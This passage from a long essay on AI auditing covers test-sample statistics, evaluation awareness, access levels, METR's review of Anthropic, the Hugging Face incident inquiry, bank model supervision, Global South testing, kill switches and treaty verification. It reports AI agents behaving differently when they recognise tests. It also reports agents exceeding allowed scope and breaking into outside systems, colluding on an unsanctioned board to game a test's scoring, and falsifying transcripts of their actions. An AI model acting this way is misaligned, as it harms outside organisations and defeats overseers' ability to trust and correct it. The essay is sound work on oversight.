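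Output testing is much weaker against rare, severe failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each request, and an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If she does see none, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made this chance smaller than 5%. The highest failure rate she can't rule out is therefore the solution of

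(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule gave the figure of 3 in 1,000 for liver failure in the stroke-drug trial. To bring the limit down to one in a million, she needs about three million clean tests. One failure among the three million would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million, and she would then need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down.

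Software can send three million short questions fairly cheaply, but somebody has to judge the answers. At a minute each, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Another model could do the judging, but if it missed half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would double. If each test is a task that takes an AI agent several hours, almost no auditor could afford three million runs.

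The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use and don't repeat one another. An auditor may learn little more from three million rewordings of 300 questions than from the 300 questions themselves. The limit also doesn't apply to someone trying to break the model, because an attacker doesn't pick requests at random and may need to succeed only once.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

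The 3/n limit fails if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 10% carry any information, so three million clean tests would put the limit at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, the results set no limit. The auditor doesn't know what share it recognises. The tests she cares about most are probably the easiest to recognise, because a convenient opportunity to do something terrible is rare in ordinary use.

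In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Given one random test and one random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. A simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

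This experiment measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or whether they then behave differently. The suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour.

The UN panel reported that leading systems were becoming better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

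A dispute from the autumn of 2026 shows how this can leave an auditor unable to choose between two explanations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in such tests. The company and the institute disagree about whether they did so because they were better trained or because they detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good behaviour in these tests, so repeating the tests can't show which is right.

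A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In four other incidents, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An auditor should probably want a model to behave well even when it believes that nothing is at stake, and exercises like these at least show whether it does.

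*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also lists as an advantage of black-box audits that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is true of the toy welfare network, which cannot represent whether a form is real, but it is no longer a safe assumption about frontier models.

### Partial access and white-box access

Partial access might, for example, let an auditor see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, read its full chain of thought where customers see only a summary, or test a version with the safety filters switched off. Each reduces the auditor's guesswork. Suppose a decision depends on one word, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 1 in 10,000. She would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that refusal once, but only one run if she can read the probabilities. Switching off the filters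 shows whether the model itself declines a dangerous request or a separate program blocks the answer. This matters if someone might steal the model and run it without the filters.

White-box access allows an auditor to experiment on the model. She can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail, while a black-box tester has to guess. She can also train a copy of the model for a few more hours. If this reveals a skill the model had seemed to lack, the model was probably close to having it already or was holding it back. She can also repeat the Sonnet 4.5 suppression experiment on the newer Claude models, the obvious next step in the dispute over why they behave better.

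A white-box audit does not reveal a model's intentions, and because interpretability methods are limited, an audit that finds nothing is still only weak evidence that there is nothing to find. It is stronger evidence than a black-box audit that finds nothing, though, because the auditor has searched in more ways and the model has had fewer chances to mislead the auditor by behaving differently during testing.

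### The company behind the model

An auditor with complete access to one model can describe it accurately and still misjudge the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship model would not cover the adapted version that the welfare ministry bought, or a tool that the company added later. Good safeguards on the public product also offer little protection if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly protected training system.

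It also matters when auditors get access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models a company uses internally, and many depend on its monitoring and its response to warning signs. An auditor can learn about these only from documents, logs and staff.

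Asking a company for records can uncover incidents that its own search missed, even when it had every reason to look carefully. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

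### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic's August risk report argues that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that any severe misalignment the company has missed is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

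In October, METR's staff reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they call "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither.

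The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

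A foreign government with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. It would also need to know why the reviewers agreed with the company. If they considered the risk low because the model was incompetent, rather than because of lasting safeguards, that protection would end once the company trained a better model.

Anthropic has since given METR a much closer view, announcing what it called employee-like access on 15 October. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, though Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November they published two studies of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone had prepared for. METR's *Review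 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, say that there were redactions, and include a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But other experts can't check the reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

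In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors compare accounts with rules that thousands of accountants share, whereas METR's staff had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence.

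### Explaining the Hugging Face break-in from records

An incident is easier to investigate in one respect, because investigators already know that something happened and can ask why. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers examine the records on its premises. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their unedited chains of thought.

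The records established most of what the agents did. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They assigned each other tasks and sometimes ruined their own chances in the test to get information for the group. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

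The records also changed the account of the motive. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had initially said that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and were looking for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. They believed that the program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, though as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. Removing the impossible tasks might have reduced this motive more than securing the answers better, which would have had little effect on it.

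The investigators identified these motives without tracing them through the network's weights. They read what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves, and compared it with what the agents did next. Chains of thought can be unfaithful, but these agents were unusually frank in theirs. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group. If they had been writing for an investigator, they would presumably have left out these admissions. Those that looked for ways to alter the record of their actions also seemed uninterested in altering the record of their reasoning.

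Some agents altered the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. The investigators noticed only small trials, but could not rule out better-hidden cases. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Nobody could tell them why a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

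The logs left open why the agents were like this in the first place. The investigators could not run the main model involved, so they couldn't change its circumstances and see whether it would have refused to do something worse. OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed to leave several questions out of the inquiry:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it arose in training and how to correct it
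- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, and its own investigation, were any good.

An aviation investigator and a ministry deciding whether to keep using OpenAI's models would both regard most of these as the purpose of the audit.

The inquiry also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company first offered the researchers two days, then invited them back twice with fuller data, and they substantially expanded and revised their findings as a result. It limited how many passages of raw reasoning they could quote. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing choices were affected by worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have had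 to make that trade-off. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

### How sure does the auditor need to be?

Two audits can both report no serious problem yet deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

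| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the audit can establish | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions, with filters on or off; selected internal information | Some errors in the company's claims about one system | Possible already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | Whether the company ran its tests as described, and whether the audited model is the one in use | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
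| 3, high | Years | White-box access to all models; any area of concern | Subtler errors, and some deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. That is tolerable when a regulator can fine a company for lying, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between states that expect each other to cheat. They call only level 4 "treaty-grade".

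The welfare ministry wouldn't need most of this. To find out whether the tool wrongly refuses benefits to people who have recently moved, it needs the tool's outputs, a version of the tool that stays the same during testing, and the benefit rules. White-box access would help it trace the cause of a fault but isn't needed to show that the fault exists. Much deeper access is needed to check a claim that no customer can use a model to build a biological weapon, or that a model will not sabotage the company's own safety research. Output tests can't confirm failure rates as low as these claims require, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

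This suggests organising an audit around particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outsiders try to verify or falsify each one and report publicly. Cotra objects that companies don't currently make claims precise enough for this. She is probably right about the broadest ones, such as "the risk of catastrophe is low". But companies could already make precise narrower claims, for instance that their monitoring covers every internal use of a model, or that nobody rewarded the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. An auditor with logs and staff interviews could discover that either claim was false.

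### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Access is of little use if the auditor can't risk displeasing the company. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

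One proposed remedy is for governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers against goals the government sets. The American nonprofit Fathom has promoted this idea. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which developers would have to buy oversight from a private regulator licensed and supervised by the government. The appeal is that private bodies can pay specialists more than most governments will and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law.

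Developers may choose whichever licensed body asks the fewest questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model this body on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. These measures help only if the supervisor can tell a careful audit from a lenient one, which would require it to repeat a sample of audits. A government that licenses private verifiers would therefore still need some experts of its own, though far fewer than if it did all the work itself.

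### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to be wary of giving auditors access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Secure access on the company's premises is a fairly convincing way to let auditors study a model's weights without leaking them. Auditors can work in a controlled room on company machines, using software that lets them run white-box experiments without holding a copy of the model, and nobody can memorise hundreds of billions of numbers. The company still has to trust the auditors not to plant malicious software or help an outside attacker, but it already has to trust many of its employees in the same way, and a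 good audit would check its defences against both threats.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor who works for several companies can't easily forget what she read at the last one, and a new training method might fit on one page. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the team under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system analyse it and give the auditors only the results. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. The analogy is reasonable, although a financial auditor rarely learns anything that would let a competitor catch up by several months.

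Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can see what the public can't, such as details of computing and training, and publish reasoned conclusions. The November redactions show the drawback of this arrangement. A better one would let the company withhold evidence from its competitors but would give a regulator the full report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases. Other governments still wouldn't see the evidence unless the regulator had to share the report with them or they had taken part in the audit.

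Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the largest developers. The Hugging Face inquiry used computing worth about $400,000, and Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on outside evaluation, though no law requires it. A small company could not afford anything similar, which is a reason to reserve the deeper audits for developers of the most capable models. Even with enough money, it takes time to find or train people who can do the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

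## Could regulators and foreign governments use the explanations they are given?

An overseer who receives an evaluator's findings needs some of the evaluator's expertise, because an explanation gives her no control if she can't judge whether it is good. Bank supervisors are probably better equipped to judge explanations than any other public officials. They have assessed banks' mathematical models for decades, they can demand documents from the banks they license, and they usually learn within a few years which loans went bad. If they have trouble with AI models, a ministry that has just bought its first one will have more trouble than they do.

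### What bank supervisors expect

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reviewed six sets of guidelines on managing the risks of such models. The guidelines came from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability, but many of their provisions take it for granted:

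- directors should understand a model well enough to challenge it
- the documentation must set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits
- people who did not build the model must check that it is conceptually sound
- under the American guidance, staff who use the model should be able to question its assumptions when the results make no sense.

Suppose a bank's model is a table that gives applicants 10 points for each year in their current job. A validator can ask why time in a job should matter, compare the points with past defaults, and object if two years in a job outweigh a bankruptcy. A deep neural network has no such table, so the validator has to rely on methods such as feature attribution, whose scores can be misleading.

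Under the guidelines, banks should also examine riskier models more closely, and complexity counts as a risk. The demand for explanation is therefore greatest for the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find somewhat ironic. Arguably the rules should work this way, because people need little protection from a model as simple as a points table.

Buying a model from another company makes all this harder. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties. The American guidance accepts that a bank using a bought model may have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs change, and on comparisons with other models. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information. The central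 bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. It requires a firm to treat a bought model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, which, read literally, would rule out every frontier model.

A supervisor can also be too quick to trust her own sense of a good explanation. Dutch authorities have pointed out that one rule for credit models requires "plausible and intuitive" results, although an AI model's unintuitive results are sometimes better estimates. Intuition did help with the pneumonia network that rated asthmatics as low-risk, because any doctor would find that odd. But a supervisor who relied on intuition would also reject correct findings that were surprising. Only data on what happened to the borrowers or patients can show whether a surprising result is correct.

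### When better performance might excuse a weaker explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. As a first step, a bank that wanted to use a complex model would have to show how much better the model performed than a simpler one in various scenarios. If the complex model was "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the bank use it even though it did not fully meet the explainability standard.

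They would limit this waiver to models that fall only somewhat short of the standard, and the supervisor would also have to consider how risky the use was. The bank would need continuous monitoring, human oversight, and safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, with some tests run by outsiders. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations. Where an error could seriously hurt customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as a flaw appeared.

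For models that calculate a bank's required capital, they suggest allowing the models only for certain kinds of loan or setting a stricter output floor. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital against a group of loans, and the bank's own model says €50 million is enough. With a floor of 80% of the standard requirement, the bank must hold €80 million. Even if the model is wrong for reasons nobody can find, it can't lower the bank's required capital by more than €20 million.

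A floor is attractive because the supervisor can know the most the model can do without understanding how it works. The welfare ministry could do something similar by letting its tool approve claims but sending every proposed refusal to a caseworker, who would decide the case afresh. The tool could then waste public money by approving claims it shouldn't, but it couldn't deny anyone a benefit by itself.

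The waiver is harder to defend than the floor because it depends on proof of better performance. A model trained and tested in years of steady growth may perform well until the first recession. *Managing explanations* also cites Canadian work suggesting that complex models are not always more accurate than interpretable ones, in which case a bank would give up explainability without gaining accuracy. Supervisors also need staff who can judge the bank's evidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call training them "no trivial task" and point out that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand. They were expressing their own views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements, so none of this is a standard that banks must follow.

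### Governments that buy AI from abroad

A government that imports an AI system usually lacks the supervisor's staff and legal power over the company. Most UN member states can't build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on, or fully adapt them to local conditions, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Most of the computers needed for serious experiments are also in other countries. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%.

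These governments have also had little say in what developers must explain. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions of AI governance. The figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, which looked at a sample of international governance efforts and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

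That count is now a little out of date. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and allAfrica reported Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. But a government can be interested in AI and attend every meeting, and still have no staff who can understand a developer's safety report.

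Even a minister with good advisers may receive evidence that doesn't apply to her country. AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. A Kenyan official would learn very little about such scams from a truthful, detailed explanation of how a developer's filters catch bank fraud in English.

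### Testing at home

On 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel published a brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity. It says they can use existing systems, adapt models with openly available weights or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A country that chooses a narrow, task-specific system doesn't need to match the frontier companies. Such a system is also easier to oversee, since testers know what to check.

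For an importing government, the most useful advice in the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is about language. The brief describes test sets that countries develop with native speakers to see how a system performs locally. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel advises governments to run such tests, including on dialects, before they use a model in public services.

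A test like this can be small. Suppose the welfare tool's maker says that it misjudges 2% of applications, but has tested it only in English. The Kenyan ministry asks experienced caseworkers to prepare 300 applications in Swahili and 300 in English, and to agree on the right decision for each. The tool makes 6 mistakes in English, matching the maker's 2%, and 24 in Swahili. If language made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance in about one in a thousand such tests. The ministry has learned something important that the developer may not know, without examining the model's internals. A test of this size would be useless for finding a one-in-a-million failure, but most errors that matter to a benefits office are far more common than that.

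Most governments seem not to require checks before they start using AI, even among those that could easily afford them. According to OECD figures cited by Boechat, 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

### The lean cattle of Kenya

Local knowledge can also expose a fault that a technically correct explanation would hide. *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI* (Effoduh 2024), a Carnegie Endowment article, draws on 255 interviews, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Effoduh met Kenyan herders who used image-recognition software to check the health of their cattle. The software regularly misdiagnosed their Boran and Sahiwal cows, often labelling them undernourished.

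These breeds are small and lean because they have adapted to walking long distances to graze and living on less feed. The platform displayed an ideal-weight template that resembled Western breeds such as the Holstein, Angus and Hereford, which farmers have bred to be large. Effoduh thinks the training data may have been partly responsible. The herders sensed that the software didn't suit their animals, but they had no way to confirm this, ask about the template or tell the developers which breeds they kept. Some found it hard to justify the supplements and special diets the platform recommended, even though the advice may sometimes have been sound.

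An engineer could have added an explanation to each diagnosis, saying that the animal's outline is narrower than the reference and its estimated weight is 20% too low. This explanation could describe the computation accurately, and another engineer would probably accept it. But it would not help the herder, who can already see that his cow is thin. He needs to know which breeds the reference came from. Then he could discount the diagnosis for a healthy Boran and still take it seriously for a cow that had lost weight since last month.

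Effoduh argues that developers should state the main context of a model's training at the outset. This would make the system more transparent without requiring an account of its internal workings. It would also help with faults that feature attribution can't reveal. None of the credit-scoring tools Effoduh came across in sub-Saharan Africa could explain the reliability people show by paying regularly into a *chama*, a traditional savings and lending group. If a model's data leaves out those payments, feature attribution won't reveal the omission.

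The interviews are good evidence of what users lacked, but they don't show whether better explanations would have led to better decisions. Much of the article is about trust, which further explanation can increase even when a model isn't trustworthy.

### Barbados asks for an off switch

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a form of control that doesn't require an explanation of how a model works. When asked at the Bridgetown summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said that it should, and that being able to stop using what she had bought "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica.

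This is a good demand for a government's own systems, and fairly easy to meet. The welfare tool reads applications through an account on the ministry's computers, so if the ministry controls that account, it can disable the tool within minutes, whether or not the supplier agrees. The contract should also let the ministry stop paying without a penalty. Then, if the ministry finds 24 mistakes in 300 Swahili applications, it can stop using the tool without waiting for the supplier to explain them.

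But the switch helps only if the ministry can tell that something is wrong, which still requires tests and monitoring. The ministry also needs another way to decide applications. If it handles 10,000 a day and has dismissed most of its caseworkers, turning off the tool would leave thousands of people without a decision, and officials would be slow to do it. Switching off a model also does not reverse the refusals it has already caused, so the ministry would need records that let it find and reopen them.

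Mottley was also asked whether an AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes. Her switch would not stop such an attack. The agent might be working for a customer in another country, or only for the developer itself, like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the attack could continue even if Barbados cancelled every contract with the developer. Only whoever runs the agent, or a government with power over them, could shut it down at the source. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that some American lawmakers sought that power for their own government in July 2026. If they got it, Barbados would have to rely on Washington to use it in time.

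Larger buyers face the same limit. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The objection in the headline is that a country would still be exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States if it turned off AI at home. That seems right about attacks from abroad, but it's a poor reason for a country to give up the ability to stop a faulty system in its own hospitals or benefit offices.

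The supplier may also be able to end a government's access to a model. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) described the worry among America's allies that Washington could cut them off. A clause that lets Barbados stop using a model does not oblige anyone to keep supplying it. Running an open-weight model on the government's own machines solves this, since the developer can't revoke access and the government can still turn off its own copy. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that people can strip the safeguards from such models, and that their developers can't monitor misuse or intervene. The option that gives a state the most control over its own use of AI therefore also protects it least from how others use it.

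A small country may also struggle to get the clause. A developer could decide that a special contract with Barbados is not worth the trouble, but it would find it harder to refuse a whole region. At the same summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before gaining access to markets. Several small states buying together could likewise attach Mottley's condition to their purchases.

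### Sharing the work of checking

Governments could also test AI systems together. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions regional safety institutes and secondments, in which a regulator's staff work temporarily alongside technical experts. Sharing evaluators could save a lot of money. If fifteen Caribbean governments shared a team of 30, each would pay for only two evaluators, who couldn't do much on their own.

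Test materials are even easier to share than people. A Swahili test set developed in Nairobi would also be useful in Tanzania, with some changes for local usage. According to Xinhua, the panel's brief found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity but receive the least money. This looks like the best place to start with a small budget. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems, so a shortage of suitable languages won't limit this work soon.

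A shared centre could test whether a model interprets Swahili correctly, resists attempts to get round its safeguards and behaves consistently from week to week. Kenya and Tanzania have different benefit rules, so each ministry would still have to run its own trial to find out whether the tool applies the national rules correctly.

Governments could save more effort by accepting each other's test results. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) records support for mutual recognition as a way to reduce the burden of complying with many national rules and to help developing countries avoid getting locked in to one set of them. Recognition is safe only when the test matches how the model will be used. A certificate should state the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and the languages in which the centre tested it, so that governments don't accept a pass in English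 as evidence that the model is safe in other languages.

Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists 14 countries that have nominated institutions to an international network for building AI capacity, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda, and Trinidad and Tobago. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, is not on the list. The network could train people and develop tests, but its members would still need contracts or laws to get anything from an American company beyond what customers can see.

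Some of the expertise has to be close to the people affected. Effoduh found a women's health organisation in Tanzania using an AI tool to interpret ultrasound scans. When the tool flagged a possible problem without giving a reason, or changed its assessment from one scan to the next, some of the women grew worried or stopped trusting it. The staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the foreign developers to train them in how the tool performed and where it fell short. They then sat with the women, explained the measurements in Swahili, described possible errors and said when a standard follow-up was needed. This gave the women someone to talk to who knew both pregnancy and the tool's weaknesses, which a written explanation could not do. Effoduh doesn't report whether it led to better care.

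AI tools could help a regulator translate a technical file, draft test cases, or compare a developer's claims with its logs. A small authority may have no other way to get through the material. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on AI agents for the same reason and found that they were often unreliable. A regulator in Nairobi may also find that her tool is weakest in the languages she needs to check. If it runs on a model from the company she is examining, it may share the faults she is looking for.

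She can measure how much the tool misses without understanding how it works. Suppose it reviews 10,000 of the welfare system's Swahili decisions and flags 300 as wrong. Her staff check all 300 and confirm that every one is wrong. They also check a random 200 of the 9,700 decisions it passed and find six mistakes, or 3%. That suggests about 290 mistakes among all the decisions it passed, though the true number could plausibly be from about 110 to 620. The tool has probably missed around half of the errors. Her staff have read 500 files instead of 10,000, and the ministry already employs the people this work requires, who know Swahili and the benefit rules.

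## Can states check each other's compliance without understanding the models?

A ministry can use its case files to measure how often its own AI tools go wrong, but a government has no such records of what a rival state is doing with AI, and the rival may try hard to mislead it. Arms control has long dealt with this problem by limiting things that inspectors can count, such as missiles, which they can count without knowing how the guidance systems work. A treaty on AI could likewise limit the computing that goes into a model without anyone having to explain the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants democratic governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

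*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one common form of such a rule, the compute threshold, which is an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors therefore have to account for everything above it. Negotiators could express the threshold as total operations or as operations per second, and would have to list the types of chip that count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are better to count than the other ingredients of AI, because electricity has too many other uses and code and data take up almost no space.

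Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 operations until it has passed certain tests. Each declares its AI chips and what it used them for. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

- the declared work happened as described
- the declared work obeyed the rules
- the declared data centres did no other large job
- there are no large undeclared data centres.

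A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these four checks, so strengthening the other three does little to prevent cheating. Only the check on the rules might involve examining a model's behaviour, and only if the rules mention behaviour.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to make these checks, which they call layers. Three use technology and three rely on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material, with more on physical inspection. The table combines the two.

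| Mechanism | What inspectors could confirm | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits to data centres and chip counts | How many chips are where | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Usable now, but of unknown reliability |
| National intelligence | Violations, even without the other state's cooperation | Exists now, but other countries can't easily check the findings |
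| Tests inside secured chips | That the tested model is the one in use | Early versions exist, but may not withstand a determined state |
| Chips that log their own work | Which code and data a chip ran | Some features exist, but are not secure enough |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That the declared work took place | Needs neutral facilities and defences against faked records |
| Power meters and similar sensors | That known chips did no other large job | Needs research |
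| Taps on the links between chips | That the chips did the declared work and no other | Needs research and, in the strongest form, new hardware |

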